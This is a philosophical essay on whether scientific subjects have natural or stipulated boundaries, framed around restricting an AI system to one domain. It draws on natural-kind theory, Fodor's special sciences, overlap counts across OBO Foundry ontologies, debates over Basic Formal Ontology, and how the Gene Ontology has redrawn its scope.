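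A more immediate obstacle to getting subjects out of Magnus's theory is that his definition takes the domain as given. Once someone has said what chemistry covers, the definition can be used to identify the kinds that chemists need, but using those kinds to say what chemistry covers would be circular. Magnus treats domains flexibly. He says that species, predators and groups of animals with similar immune systems are natural kinds in somewhat different domains, then adds that all of them are natural kinds in the domain of biology. That is reasonable if a domain can be as broad or narrow as the discussion requires, but it doesn't establish where biology stops.

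### A subject is not a kind

Unlike gold atoms, bears and fleas, chemistry is something people do, and its parts include questions, methods and a body of results. Dudley Shapere tried to describe what holds such a subject together. His *Discovery, Rationality, and Progress in Science* (1974) starts from the body of information that scientists treat as an object of investigation at a particular stage. His *Remarks on the Concepts of Domain and Field* (1984) defines a domain simply as the set of things studied in an investigation, which is close to Magnus's use of the word. For an AI system, though, the boundary has to sort knowledge and questions as well as things.

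Shapere's domains can merge as people learn more. In the nineteenth century, scientists came to see electricity, magnetism, chemistry and light as related closely enough to justify looking for a common account. The connections they discovered made the old divisions less useful, although the phenomena themselves had not changed.

A subject can't be identified only by the things it studies. Zoologists and parasitologists study some of the same fleas, and Khalidi concludes that we also have to specify the interests behind an enquiry. He thinks even this is insufficient, and borrows William Wimsatt's idea of levels of organisation, such as atoms, molecules and cells.

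Darden and Maull (1977), in *Interfield Theories*, describe more fully what they call a field. It has a central problem, facts that bear on the problem, some expectations about what a solution would look like, and techniques for finding one. It may also have theories and a special vocabulary. The central problem of genetics is to explain how characteristics pass from parents to offspring, and its original technique was to breed organisms and count the results. Cytology, the study of cells, relies mainly on the microscope. Darden and Maull don't assume that all of science divides into fields that exclude one another, and they wouldn't expect it to, because fields evolve.

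By 1903 geneticists and cytologists were both studying heredity. Geneticists wanted to know where the genes were, but their breeding experiments couldn't show them. Cytologists could see chromosomes in the nuclei of cells but couldn't tell how these affected individual traits. In 1903 and 1904 Walter Sutton and Theodor Boveri independently proposed that the genes were in or on the chromosomes. Darden and Maull call this an interfield theory, meaning one that explains how two fields are related.

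The theory let biologists use findings in cytology to make predictions in genetics, and vice versa. An organism has many more genes than chromosomes, so some genes should be inherited together, and breeding experiments later found that they are. Geneticists already knew that many traits are inherited independently, so Sutton predicted that an organism passes on a random mixture of the chromosomes from its mother and father. Cytologists had believed that each parent's set stayed together, and had to correct themselves. They had also seen chromosomes intertwine, but paid this little attention until Thomas Hunt Morgan connected it with the way linked genes sometimes separate.

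It is hard to say how many subjects this left. Darden and Maull prefer to say there were still two, connected by a theory. They think Shapere would probably have seen one larger domain. They also consider whether a third field had formed between the original two, as the name "cytogenetics" suggests, but find this needlessly complicated. These interpretations don't differ on any fact about genes or chromosomes. Two chemists who disagree about whether a sample is gold can analyse it, but no further experiment would settle whether genetics and cytology are one subject.

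The philosopher John Wilkins, in *Domains and theories in science* (2011) on his blog Evolving Thoughts, warns against assuming that the way universities divide up science matches any important division in nature. He points out that the separation of biology from chemistry makes no difference to nature. But he also thinks a subject can start as a social invention and become more natural as people gain experience, and he gives medieval herbalism as an example.

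Boyd's theory suggests how natural a subject might be. The problems, techniques and vocabulary of chemistry occur together partly because people learn more by studying them together, and partly because teachers and journals pass them on as a package. Chemistry might then be a property cluster, as a species is. It would have a real core that most chemists would mostly agree on, and the vague edge that Boyd accepts for species, where there could be many disputed cases.

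### Why economics doesn't line up with physics

One could try to separate subjects by the size of what they study, with physics at the bottom and chemistry, biology, psychology and economics stacked above it. This would work best if each category in a higher science corresponded to one in the science below. *Historical Kinds and the "Special Sciences"* (Millikan, 2021) gives the example of baking soda, which cooks know bubbles when mixed with something sour. A chemist can identify baking soda with NaHCO₃, the sour taste with hydrogen ions and the gas in the bubbles with carbon dioxide, and then derive the cooks' rule from chemistry.

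Jerry Fodor argued that the sciences above physics, which he called special sciences, mostly don't match it like this. Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, writes a law of a special science as

*S*₁*x* → *S*₂*x*

which means roughly that whenever something of kind *S*₁ happens, it brings about something of kind *S*₂. To reduce this to physics in the strict sense, one needs a physical law *P*₁*x* → *P*₂*x*, together with two "bridge laws" that match the categories, *S*₁*x* ↔ *P*₁*x* and *S*₂*x* ↔ *P*₂*x*.

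His example is Gresham's law, which says that bad money drives out good. When coins of equal face value contain different amounts of silver, people spend the poor ones and hoard the rest. The law is about monetary exchange. Fodor is happy to say that every monetary exchange is a physical event. But some involve strings of wampum, some involve dollar bills, and some involve signing a cheque. The best available bridge is then a long list of alternatives,

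*S*₁*x* ↔ *P*₁*x* or *P*₂*x* or … or *Pₙx*

and the items on that list have nothing interesting in common as far as physics is concerned. Fodor doesn't think such a list is a physical kind. It is a law that sunlight makes green plants produce carbohydrates, and it is a law that friction causes heat. Nobody would combine them into a law that either sunlight on plants or friction causes either carbohydrates or heat.

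Jaegwon Kim objected that if the physical events are so varied, it is mysterious that any generalisation holds across all of them. He compared such categories to jade, a name for two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. Tests on jadeite alone give no good reason to expect the same results from nephrite. In defending his own view, Fodor asked why there is anything except physics, and admitted that he didn't know. Loewer (2009) takes up that question in *Why is there anything except physics?*

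Fodor thinks special sciences such as economics exist because of how the world is put together, and would exist even if physics were easier to do. If he is right, economics has its own categories that correspond to something in the world, and an economist could learn Gresham's law without knowing the atomic makeup of coins. That would be partly good news for anyone who wants to confine a system to economics.

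The boundary can't separate one set of things from another, because everything an economist studies is also a physical thing. Fodor also expects the laws of special sciences to have exceptions that only a more basic science can explain. For example, a psychologist may have a good generalisation about how people remember lists that fails, for physiological reasons, for someone with concussion. A system that knew only psychology could learn the generalisation, and perhaps notice that it sometimes failed, but it couldn't explain why. In *Unity of Science*, Tahko asks how people can explain higher-level phenomena through lower-level ones if the sciences are disunified. Whatever the answer, scientists do explain things this way, so even a science with its own kinds may need to borrow explanations.

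### From gold to chemistry

Gold and the other kinds that chemistry studies are real and have sharp boundaries, but this doesn't show that chemistry itself has a real, sharp boundary.

Both premises are true, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because gold doesn't belong to chemistry in particular. Chemists study what will dissolve it, physicists use the theory of relativity to explain why it is yellow, doctors have treated arthritis with gold compounds, and historians study how the search for it affected the Americas. The proton count that identifies a lump of metal as gold doesn't determine which of these questions are chemical.

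Limiting chemistry to the chemical properties of gold and other substances leaves open which properties are chemical. How a substance reacts with acid obviously counts. Radioactive decay is less obvious, since it turns one element into another but happens in the nucleus, which belongs to physics. Ernest Rutherford, who considered himself a physicist, won the 1908 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for studying such decay.

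The argument would fail even if every kind were as sharply defined as gold, because a domain boundary has to sort knowledge, data, questions or answers, not the things they are about. One sentence can be about several kinds at once. "Gold salts reduce inflammation in the joints" mentions a family of compounds, a biological process and a part of the body. Exact definitions of all three wouldn't be enough to assign the sentence to one subject.

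### Drawing the line anyway

A developer may reply that this doesn't matter, because a boundary can be useful without being natural. People don't suddenly become fit to vote when they turn 18, but legislators still set a voting age because everybody knows it in advance and any clerk can check it. Testing each person's maturity would be slower and much easier to abuse. Although 17 or 19 might work as well as 18, the choice isn't completely arbitrary, because 4 would clearly be too young.

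Courts also draw lines of this sort around kinds of things. In *Nix v. Hedden* (1893), an importer argued that his tomatoes were fruit and so exempt from the American duty on vegetables. The Supreme Court accepted that tomatoes are botanically fruit, but ruled that they were vegetables for tariff purposes because people eat them with dinner and not for dessert.

I think this reply succeeds against anyone who says that subjects can't have boundaries merely because nature didn't supply them.

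Plato's division between ten thousand and all other numbers was unnatural but exact. A developer can likewise decree that, for one system, chemistry includes reaction rates and excludes radioactive decay, which settles those two cases.

A stipulated boundary removes vagueness only if people can apply its terms. A voting age is easier to apply than a subject boundary because age is a single number recorded on a birth certificate. A rule could admit only "texts mainly about chemistry", but "mainly about" may be as vague as the word it was supposed to clarify. A list of approved compounds or journals is easier to apply, though it will include and exclude some items for no good reason, just as a voting age excludes some sensible sixteen-year-olds.

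Stipulating a subject's boundary doesn't change what the subject depends on. Suppose biologists in 1903 had decreed that genetics consists only of the results of breeding experiments. The boundary would have been reasonably clear, but geneticists who respected it couldn't have found out where genes are or given a good explanation of why some traits tend to be inherited together. That explanation involves chromosomes, which the decree would have excluded.

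Invented subjects such as chess are the exception, because people made them closed. Chemists study something nobody invented, so how much outside knowledge they need has to be discovered. W. V. Quine and Jerry Fodor, in his later work, both gave general reasons to doubt that anyone could set the limit of that knowledge in advance.

Stipulating a boundary also doesn't stop anyone from drawing conclusions across it. In 1913 Alfred Sturtevant, a student of Morgan's, published a map of six genes on a fruit-fly chromosome, worked out from breeding records. Two genes on the same chromosome separate more often the further apart they are. Suppose genes A and B separate in 5% of offspring, B and C in 10%, and A and C in about 15%. The simplest explanation is that the three genes lie along a line with B in the middle. Sturtevant's knowledge of chromosomes suggested what to look for, but he got his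 distances from counting flies. The imaginary decree of 1903 would have put his conclusion outside genetics, even though all of his data fell within it.

A voting age works because the legislature wants to assign a right, and a rule can do that by itself. A developer who restricts an AI system usually wants to control its knowledge or abilities. Sorting documents by subject determines only which ones the system can read. The developer still has to find out which excluded material the system needs, and what it can infer about excluded subjects from the documents it has.

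## Could biomedical ontologies be kept from overlapping?

For about twenty years, biologists and philosophers have been trying to divide up the life sciences by agreement. They give each subject its own ontology and ask every team to stay within its subject. The boundaries can be artificial, as long as they are clear enough to stop two teams from defining the same thing. Other researchers have counted how often this fails, and their counts are unusually good evidence of how well people can draw boundaries between neighbouring subjects by agreement.

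The Gene Ontology, a vocabulary for describing what genes and their products do, dates from 1998, and researchers in other fields soon copied the idea. According to *Coordinating virus research*, people began to worry that each discipline would end up with a vocabulary nobody else could use, which was the problem they had built ontologies to solve. By 2007 a group of them had set up the Open Biological and Biomedical Ontologies (OBO) Foundry to coordinate ontology development.

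The Foundry's central rule is orthogonality, which means that exactly one ontology should define each term and any other ontology that needs the term should reuse it. If the Cell Type ontology defines "cell", a team describing human anatomy should cite that term by its identifier instead of writing its own definition. An identifier is a code such as GO:0008150, the Gene Ontology's code for "biological process". The ontologies are also meant to share an upper-level ontology, the Basic Formal Ontology (BFO), which provides a few general categories for classifying their specialist terms. BFO became an international standard, ISO/IEC 21838-2, in 2021.

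Smith and Ceusters, in *Ontological realism*, compare this approach to the international system of units. They would rather people agree on vocabularies in advance, as scientists did with the metre and the kilogram, than build their own and translate between them afterwards.

Orthogonality requires clear boundaries between ontologies, but a team can still borrow outside terms freely, as long as it doesn't redefine them. The Foundry's task is therefore easier than building a STEM AI, which requires excluding outside knowledge altogether.

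### Counting the overlaps

Ghazvinian, Noy and Musen (2011), in *How orthogonal are the OBO Foundry ontologies?*, measured how close the Foundry had come to its goal by examining 53 candidate ontologies in September 2009, March 2010 and September 2010. They converted each term's preferred name to lower case, removed spaces and other separators, and looked for identical names in different ontologies. They counted a match as reuse if one term cited the other, accepting garbled citations when the intention was clear. They counted every other match as an overlap.

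| | September 2009 | March 2010 | September 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terms in the 53 ontologies | 272,168 | 311,351 | 318,872 |
| Cases of reuse | 10,972 | 13,458 | 17,067 |
| Overlaps | 9,598 | 9,566 | 9,992 |

In the last count, 51 of the 53 ontologies (96%) overlapped with at least one other, but the number of overlaps was only 3.1% of the number of terms. Reuse had grown by more than half in a year, but only 16 ontologies (30%) reused anything, and four of those accounted for most of the reuse.

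The 3.1% is the number of overlapping pairs divided by the number of terms, so it isn't exactly the share of terms that overlapped. That share could be as high as about 6%, because each pair contains two terms. Names that appear in several ontologies lower the share, because a name in five ontologies produces ten pairs from only five terms.

The low figure is encouraging whichever way it is counted, because most terms appeared in only one ontology and so most of biomedicine's vocabulary can be divided without dispute. The 96% matters because it affects how much work the remaining terms require. Settling 100 shared terms takes agreement between two teams if only two ontologies share them, but among ten teams if the terms are spread over ten ontologies. An AI developer could similarly expect most material to be easy to sort, but almost every subject to include some disputed cases.

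The overlaps were also very unevenly distributed. In March 2010 the Foundry admitted its first six full members, including ChEBI and the Gene Ontology. ChEBI shared 8 of its 24,225 terms with the other five, and the Gene Ontology 12 of its 29,983. Of the 135 overlaps among the six, 109 were between the anatomy ontologies for the frog *Xenopus* and the zebrafish. Ghazvinian and colleagues call these six ontologies "low-hanging fruit", because most already covered separate subjects and nobody had to give up terms to join.

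Matching terms by name can also overcount overlaps in anatomy. The mouse and human ontologies both include "lung", but a mouse lung isn't a human lung. The teams could rename the terms "mouse lung" and "human lung", or keep both terms and record that the organs correspond. The underlying choice is whether to divide anatomy by species or by organ, and these divisions cut across each other as "insect" and "parasite" do.

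Matching names can also miss overlaps when synonyms share no words, as with "myocardium" and "heart muscle". In an earlier test on anatomy ontologies, a less strict version of the method found 65% of the true matches, so the stricter version probably missed more than a third. Ghazvinian and colleagues therefore treat their count as a minimum.

They concluded that full orthogonality would be "exceptionally difficult, if not impossible". Nearly every team would have to take part, and some terms, such as those in anatomy, had related meanings that were hard to reconcile. New work also kept creating overlaps. Between March and September 2010, ontologies of units, qualities and mass spectrometry acquired terms that duplicated BFO's, even though BFO exists for other ontologies to reuse.

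One year is a short time to judge such a large project. But new overlaps will keep appearing, because scientists keep needing new terms and somebody will always add one without noticing that it already exists.

### Larger and later counts

In *A Systematic Analysis of Term Reuse and Term Overlap across Biomedical Ontologies* (2016), Kamdar, Tudorache and Musen searched 377 ontologies containing 5.7 million terms. The ontologies came from BioPortal, an online repository that accepts them from inside and outside the Foundry. They matched synonyms as well as preferred names, and if A matched B and B matched C, they counted A as matching C too. This let them connect "heart muscle" with "myocardium".

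They then sorted the matching terms into groups and calculated

overlap = (*n*₁ + *n*₂ + … + *nₖ* − *k*) / *N*

where *k* is the number of groups, *nⱼ* is the number of terms in group *j*, and *N* is the total number of terms. Subtracting *k* leaves one term in each group as the original and counts only the surplus copies. If three ontologies each define heart muscle, for example, two of the definitions are surplus.

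By this measure, overlap was about 25 to 31%, while reuse was below 9%. Part of the overlap came from failed attempts at reuse. BFO's 39 terms appeared under 101 different identifiers because people had copied them from old versions or mistyped the address. After Kamdar and colleagues removed successful reuse and these failed attempts, an overlap of 13 to 17% remained.

The broader search also introduced false matches. It ignored word order, so "second phalange of the third finger" matched "third phalange of the second finger". It discarded common words such as "was", so "WAS gene", where WAS stands for Wiskott-Aldrich syndrome, matched "gene".

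Hoyt, Karis and Gyori (2025), in *Assembly and reasoning over semantic mappings at scale for biomedical data integration*, merged equivalent entries from ontologies and databases in five areas. Merging eliminated 49.7% of the entries for protein complexes, 27.1% for diseases, 21.2% for cells and cell lines, and 13.9% for anatomy. For genes it eliminated only 1.2%, mainly because one very large database covers far more species than all the others. Missing or mistaken matches could have made any of these figures too low or too high.

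Both studies show that duplication is common outside agreements like the Foundry's. Neither repeated the 2010 count on the Foundry's own ontologies, so they don't show whether it has reduced its overlaps since then. Vendetti, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *BioPortal*, report that the repository now holds 1,549 ontologies and about 102 million mappings between their terms, most of them generated by software. Much of the field therefore still translates between vocabularies after they are built, which Smith and Ceusters had hoped to avoid.

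### Deciding who owns a term

The OBO Foundry's *Principle* on scope requires every ontology to have a stated subject, ideally a fairly narrow one, and to stay within it. A team that needs an outside term should import it from the appropriate ontology. If no such ontology exists and the need is urgent, the team can write the term itself, but should keep it in a separate module that others can take over later. The Foundry says the rule's wording is still in progress.

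Software can do little to check whether biomedical ontologies overlap. *OBO Foundry in 2021* (Jackson, Matentzoglu and colleagues, 2021) explains that the automated test looks for a subject label in an ontology's registry entry and lists any other ontologies with the same label. A person still has to judge whether the terms fit the subject. Jackson and colleagues also acknowledge that many of the ontologies break many of the Foundry's principles.

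In its *Principle* on collaboration, the OBO Foundry asks the builders of overlapping ontologies to work out how to divide the subject or whether to merge. If they can't agree, the Foundry's advisers can mediate. For example, the developers of two ontologies that covered statistics used the Foundry's mailing list to discuss how to work together. A working group also compared seven ontologies relevant to COVID-19 and found that one, CIDO, was broad enough to include another, IDO-COVID-19. The group decided to fold IDO-COVID-19 into CIDO, according to *A community effort for COVID-19 Ontology Harmonization*.

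Other duplications last for years. The Foundry has two general ontologies of disease, the Disease Ontology and Mondo, and the OBO Foundry (2026) reports new work on both. Hospitals can now use Mondo's terms in a widely used medical records system, and the Disease Ontology has been adding Spanish translations. The two ontologies have separate users, so neither team has an obvious reason to give up its own in favor of the other.

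The Foundry settles these cases by negotiation, and the outcome depends partly on who already maintains what. This is a good way to assign terms, though a developer working alone could do it faster because they wouldn't need to negotiate.

But assigning every term to a subject doesn't sort the documents that use those terms. The paper on paracetamol overdose would still mix terms from ChEBI, an anatomy ontology and the Gene Ontology.

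### The categories at the top

BFO is meant to make separately built ontologies fit together. In *Biomedical Ontologies*, Smith traces this idea to Aristotle, who looked for a small set of highest categories under which the terms of every science would fall. Aristotle distinguished substances, such as a horse, from things a substance can gain or lose, such as its colour.

BFO's main division is between continuants and occurrents. A continuant, such as a heart, is wholly present whenever it exists and stays the same thing over time. An occurrent, such as a heartbeat, unfolds over time and has earlier and later parts.

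BFO also divides continuants into independent and dependent ones. A heart is independent, but its shape is dependent because the shape can't exist without the heart. Some dependent continuants can move from one bearer to another. The text of a prescription, for example, survives if a pharmacist copies it and throws away the original. Others, which BFO calls realizable entities, become apparent only when something happens. A glass is brittle all along, for example, but we see its brittleness when it breaks. Functions are also realizable entities.

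The categories exclude one another, so nothing can be both a continuant and an occurrent. This lets a computer detect when two teams have described the same thing in incompatible ways.

Slater, Gkoutos and Hoehndorf (2020) ran such a check in *Towards semantic interoperability*. In 2018 they merged the nine ontologies that the Foundry had judged to satisfy its principles, which contained 207,105 classes in total. Of these, 636 had definitions that contradicted each other, so nothing could belong to them.

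One was "MAP kinase activity", the activity of an enzyme that helps to pass signals inside cells. The Gene Ontology classed it as a molecular function, and under BFO a function is a dependent continuant. But the Gene Ontology also described the activity as part of a signalling cascade that occurs inside the cell, which makes the cascade an occurrent. The shared rules allow only occurrents to be parts of occurrents, so the activity had to be both a continuant and an occurrent.

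The Gene Ontology's developers couldn't see this contradiction by checking their own work, because they had borrowed the relation "occurs in" from another ontology without importing the rules that govern it. The conflict appeared only when Slater and colleagues restored those rules. Even a team that follows the advice to reuse terms can therefore contradict the ontology it borrowed them from.

Removing two statements from the merged ontologies eliminated all 636 contradictions, but Slater and colleagues note that this doesn't correct the underlying mistake. They suggest that the activity could "participate in" the cascade instead of being part of it. When they repeated the test on newer versions in July 2020, 39 contradictory classes remained.

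The wider collection of 132 ontologies was much less consistent, with over 300,000 contradictory classes. Slater and colleagues traced these to 117 statements, 51 of which involved a BFO category. Many of the builders had evidently adopted BFO but used its categories in different ways.

### Does a term have to name something real?

Some disagreements about BFO are philosophical and would remain even if everyone used it carefully. The best known is about universals, the repeatable types that individual things are instances of. Smith and Ceusters want builders to assume that each term in an ontology of settled science refers to a universal. In their view, "electron" and "organism" refer to universals, but "organism belonging to the King of Spain" doesn't, because what those organisms have in common is their owner.

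Their case for this rule is mostly practical. If terms only have to stand for concepts, people can combine them without limit. They can turn "nausea" and "vomiting" into "nausea or vomiting", "nausea without vomiting" or "neither nausea nor vomiting". Different teams will choose different combinations, so their vocabularies will diverge. Universals don't multiply this way, since the existence of two is no reason to believe in a third that combines them.

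Gary Merrill attacked the rule in *Ontological Realism: Methodology or Misdirection?* (2010). He holds that only individual things exist, so there are no universals for the terms to name. Smith and Ceusters reply that their method doesn't depend on whether universals exist, because someone who shares Merrill's view can treat talk of universals as shorthand for what scientists believe or how they use words, and still get all the practical benefits. This is a reasonable defence of the method, but it makes the metaphysics optional and reduces the rule to advice to use the general terms that scientists need for their theories and avoid arbitrary combinations.

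Phillip Lord and Robert Stevens doubted that this advice was good everywhere. In *Adding a Little Reality to Building Ontologies for Biology* (2010), they tried to represent the results of biological experiments with and without realist rules. They found that the rules worked well for some topics, but that important parts of science didn't fit them. Builders who insisted on the rules produced needlessly complicated models.

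Stevens had also argued, with Alan Rector and Duncan Hull, that we live among objects and that the categories we put them in "do not themselves exist". David Osumi-Sutherland, an ontology builder, answered with their own example of helium in *Review of What is an ontology?* (2010). He points out that helium atoms had properties in common long before anyone named them, unlike the members of an invented class of helium atoms, horses, unicorns and two-bedroom flats in north London. He thinks realism is useful because it gives a way to call an ontology wrong. If an ontology makes claims that scientists have good reason to reject, its users will draw false conclusions. But he accepts that there can be several correct ways to classify a thing, and that no clean line separates universals from more contingent classes.

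In *Realism for Scientific Ontologies* (2010), Michel Dumontier and Robert Hoehndorf objected to BFO's requirement that every class have real instances, because scientists also have to communicate about things that may not exist. The Higgs boson, which Smith and Ceusters use as an example, was still undetected that year, and physicists needed the term to look for it. A drug chemist similarly needs to describe molecules that nobody has made yet. Smith and Ceusters partly meet this objection by allowing more flexible "application ontologies" where research is exploratory. But someone then has to decide which parts of a science are settled, and that boundary is also vague.

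Smith and Ceusters admit there is no simple recipe for identifying universals. "Diabetes" seemed to name one disease until doctors found that it covered two, diabetes mellitus and diabetes insipidus. Two people can therefore accept the realist rule and still disagree about whether a term satisfies it. The rule also doesn't determine which subject a term belongs to, since several sciences can study the same universal, such as gold.

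### Is a function a kind of disposition?

In BFO, a disposition is something a thing has because of its physical make-up and displays under certain conditions. A function is a disposition that the thing's make-up evolved or was designed to produce. A heart is disposed both to pump blood and to make a thumping noise, but only pumping is its function, because hearts evolved to pump blood.

This classification has the advantage of explaining how functions get carried out. A heart pumps because its muscle contracts, so the function has a physical basis that biologists can study.

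Johannes Röhl and Ludger Jansen argued against treating functions as dispositions in *Why Functions Are Not Special Dispositions* (2014), relying heavily on cases of malfunction. A badly damaged heart may no longer be disposed to pump at all. Yet doctors say that it is malfunctioning, which seems to mean that it still has the function of pumping and is failing to perform it. If the function were a disposition, the heart would have lost it along with the ability to pump, and so could not be failing to perform it.

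Andrew Spear, Ceusters and Smith defended BFO's account in *Functions in Basic Formal Ontology* (2016). One possible reply to the malfunction argument is that most failing hearts still pump weakly, so they keep the disposition to some degree. On this view, a heart that can't pump at all has lost its function, and we call it defective because it belongs to a kind whose normal members can pump. This is consistent, but it implies that a heart in complete failure has no function that it is failing to perform, which a cardiologist would find odd.

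Everyone in this dispute agrees about how hearts work. Röhl and Jansen wanted to improve the classification, not to reject upper-level ontologies. People can evidently know the same facts, share a method and still disagree about the most general categories of their subject.

Whether functions are dispositions often won't affect a domain boundary, because "the heart's function is to pump blood" belongs to physiology on either view. It does matter if someone defines the boundary using these categories. Suppose the company building the drug-chemistry assistant decides to admit the dispositions of the receptors that drugs bind to, since a chemist has to know how a receptor responds to a drug. If functions are dispositions, the rule also admits what each receptor is for in the body, and with it a good deal of physiology. If Röhl and Jansen are right that functions are not dispositions, the rule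 keeps that knowledge out.

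## Why has the Gene Ontology kept changing what it covers?

The editors of the Gene Ontology (GO) have kept moving the boundary of its subject, and between November 2022 and July 2025 they removed about a tenth of its terms. The boundary has kept moving even though GO had almost no terms in common with the OBO Foundry's other early members, which suggests a clearly bounded subject.

Biologists started GO in 1998 because the databases for fruit flies, yeast and mice described genes with different keywords, which made it hard to search them all for genes that did the same job. A GO term describes what a gene product does or where it does it. A gene product is the molecule, usually a protein, that a cell makes from a gene. Curators read research papers and attach suitable terms to each gene product, and they call each attachment an annotation. Researchers often use the annotations to interpret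 large experiments. For example, if a laboratory finds 200 genes that are unusually active in a tumour, a program can check whether terms for cell division turn up among them more often than expected by chance.

### Normal function, not disease

GO has three branches. Molecular functions are things that one molecule or complex can do, biological processes are larger jobs that generally take several molecules, and cellular components are the places where the work happens. For example, the enzyme citrate synthase makes citrate (a molecular function) inside the mitochondrion (a cellular component). This reaction is one step in the tricarboxylic acid cycle (a biological process), which cells use to get energy from food.

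According to the Gene Ontology Consortium's *Introduction to GO annotations*, "mutants and roles in disease are outside the scope for GO". The gene BRCA1, for instance, normally helps repair broken DNA, and people who inherit a faulty copy have a higher risk of breast cancer. A curator can annotate BRCA1 with its role in DNA repair but not with its link to breast cancer.

This rule excludes a gene's role in disease, but not knowledge of how diseases work. Infection is normal behaviour for a microbe that lives by infecting people, so GO covers the genes it uses to infect them. GO had few terms for this at first. *How the gene ontology evolves* (Leonelli, Diehl and colleagues, 2011) describes how specialists in plant microbes helped to develop about 450 of them from 2004. The editors put these under a heading broad enough to include pregnancy and the growth of bacterial films, and by 2011 that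 heading covered more than 1,300 terms.

*The Gene Ontology knowledgebase in 2026* (Aleksander, Balhoff and colleagues, 2025) reports that the editors have since revised this area again. The new and revised terms focus on how microbial genes subvert their hosts, particularly the immune defences. They can help meet US government requirements for screening genetic sequences that could make a microbe harmful to people. A developer who borrowed GO's rule to keep knowledge of disease out of a model would therefore include some of the material they most wanted to exclude.

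Researchers also use GO to study the diseases it leaves out. They can combine its annotations, which describe what genes normally do, with patients' genetic data to work out which faulty genes are likely to cause an illness. GO alone wouldn't support that conclusion.

### How does a function relate to a process?

GO also needs boundaries between its own branches, and in 2003 the boundary between functions and processes was causing problems. The editors defined a molecular function as "the action characteristic of a gene product", yet the molecular function branch included "enzyme" and "anti-coagulant", which are substances. From 1 March that year, they added the word "activity" to almost every name in the branch, except those about binding.

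Smith, Williams and Schulze-Kremer (2003), in *The Ontology of the Gene Ontology*, agreed that calling functions activities cleared up some confusion, but argued that it left nobody able to explain how functions relate to processes. They counted a function as a continuant, because a thing keeps its function even when it isn't using it. On that view, a process is what happens when molecules exercise their functions. But an activity is an occurrent, so treating functions as activities rules out this explanation.

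A natural alternative is that activities are parts of processes, as making citrate is part of the tricarboxylic acid cycle. GO's editors seemed to believe this, since they wrote that a process is accomplished by "ordered assemblies of molecular functions". But they insisted that "part of" could connect only terms within the same branch. GO had no relation to connect the process "anti-apoptosis", which stops a cell from killing itself, to the function "apoptosis inhibitor activity".

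The editors had not fully given up the older idea of a function either. Their documentation still included tasks that a gene product "has the potential to do". By that standard, a transporter protein has transporter activity even when it has nothing to transport.

Williams and Andersen (2003), in *Bringing Ontology to the Gene Ontology*, also asked for links between the branches. They wanted GO to record, for example, that photosynthesis takes place in the thylakoid, a compartment inside plant cells. Biologists knew this, but a computer could not retrieve it from GO.

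The editors eventually dropped the restriction. The Gene Ontology Consortium's *Gene Ontology overview* gives the example of cyclin-dependent protein kinase activity, a molecular function that is part of the process "regulation of cell cycle". A term still can't be a *kind* of anything in another branch. *Modeling biochemical pathways in the gene ontology* gives two rules for adding links. A function is part of a process if cells perform it only in the course of that process, and a process has a function as a part if it always requires that function. The editors need both rules because a process may depend on a reaction that cells also use elsewhere.

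The Gene Ontology kept the word "function" but uses it to mean an activity. Aleksander and colleagues define a molecular function as a process that a single molecular machine can carry out, whereas a biological process generally involves several gene products. This answers the question from 2003, but it replaces a difference in kind with something closer to a difference in size.

*A review on Gene Ontology evaluations* describes the renaming as a partial solution because it left out the binding terms. In *Why functions are not special dispositions* (2014), Röhl and Jansen complained that GO used "molecular function" for both an activity and the ability to perform it. The same confusion caused the contradiction over MAP kinase activity that Slater and colleagues found.

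Single reactions are the hardest to place. Histones are the proteins that DNA winds around, and GO had both a function, "histone kinase activity", and a process, "histone phosphorylation", for attaching phosphate to them. Aleksander, Balhoff and colleagues (2023) explain in *The Gene Ontology knowledgebase in 2023* that this duplication was once useful. Many experiments could show only that a gene had some role in attaching phosphate to histones, not that its product attached the phosphate itself, so curators could record the process and leave the function open. As experiments improved, curators increasingly knew the function too, and having two terms for one reaction led to inconsistency. The best place for this boundary therefore depended partly on how much biologists knew.

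### The chemistry inside GO

Under the Foundry's rule that each term belongs in one ontology, chemistry belongs in ChEBI. But GO is full of terms such as "glucose transport", and an editor who files "X transport" under "Y transport" implies that X is a kind of Y. In *Dovetailing biology and chemistry*, Hill, Adams and colleagues (2013) separated the chemical names from the processes and functions and kept the hierarchy, which produced a chemical ontology that nobody had intended to write.

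The Gene Ontology (GO) contradicted itself about glucose-6-phosphate, which is glucose with a phosphate group attached. GO's process branch implied that it was both a kind of glucose and a kind of hexose phosphate (a six-carbon sugar with phosphate attached), while the function branch implied that it was a hexose phosphate but not a glucose. Each arrangement may have looked reasonable to an editor working only in that branch.

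After correcting errors of this sort, Hill and colleagues compared GO's chemistry with ChEBI's. A program matched the names and curators checked the results. The program missed some pairs because biologists and chemists used different names, such as "butanoic acid" and "butyric acid". Another 283 chemicals weren't in ChEBI. That is under 1% of the roughly 30,000 terms ChEBI then had, and its curators could simply add the ones that belonged there. Chemicals that appeared in both ontologies but in different places in the hierarchy were harder to reconcile.

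Nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA, are an example. Each consists of a base, a sugar and at least one phosphate group. A biochemist who studies carbohydrates would call a nucleotide a carbohydrate because of the sugar, while an organic chemist might call it a phosphoric ester because of the phosphate. Both are correct. But if GO used the first classification, nucleotide metabolism would be a kind of carbohydrate metabolism. Adding a phosphate to ADP to make ATP, the cell's main energy carrier, would then count as carbohydrate metabolism, even though the reaction doesn't change the sugar.

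ChEBI's developers solved this in their own ontology by linking a nucleotide to its constituents with "has functional parent" instead of "is a". The new link roughly means that a chemist could derive one molecule from the other by modifying it. A computer can't infer from this link that whatever happens to a nucleotide also happens to a carbohydrate.

With acids, the biologists did most of the adjusting. An acid that gives up a proton becomes its conjugate base, so nitrilotriacetic acid becomes nitrilotriacetate. ChEBI lists the two separately and links them. GO had filed the metabolism of nitrilotriacetate under the metabolism of carboxylic acids, which implies that the base is an acid. A chemist would call that a mistake, but biologists often use the names interchangeably because the two forms readily turn into each other in living things. The team kept ChEBI's distinction and built a bridging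 file, BioChEBI, in which an acid and its conjugate bases count as one thing for GO's purposes. Like Dupré's carpenters and botanists, the two groups had different classifications that suited their own purposes.

By October 2012, 4,403 of GO's more than 36,000 terms (about 12%) had formal definitions that referred to ChEBI. Roughly two thirds of these terms concern how living things make, break down or otherwise process chemicals. The share of GO that depends on chemistry was probably higher than 12%, because the tally of these terms by type has no entry for enzyme activities, and enzymes work by changing chemicals.

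Ghazvinian and colleagues counted few overlaps in the Foundry, but they compared whole names, so "glucose transport" didn't match "glucose". GO and ChEBI could therefore share almost no terms even though about an eighth of GO's terms relied on chemistry for their definitions.

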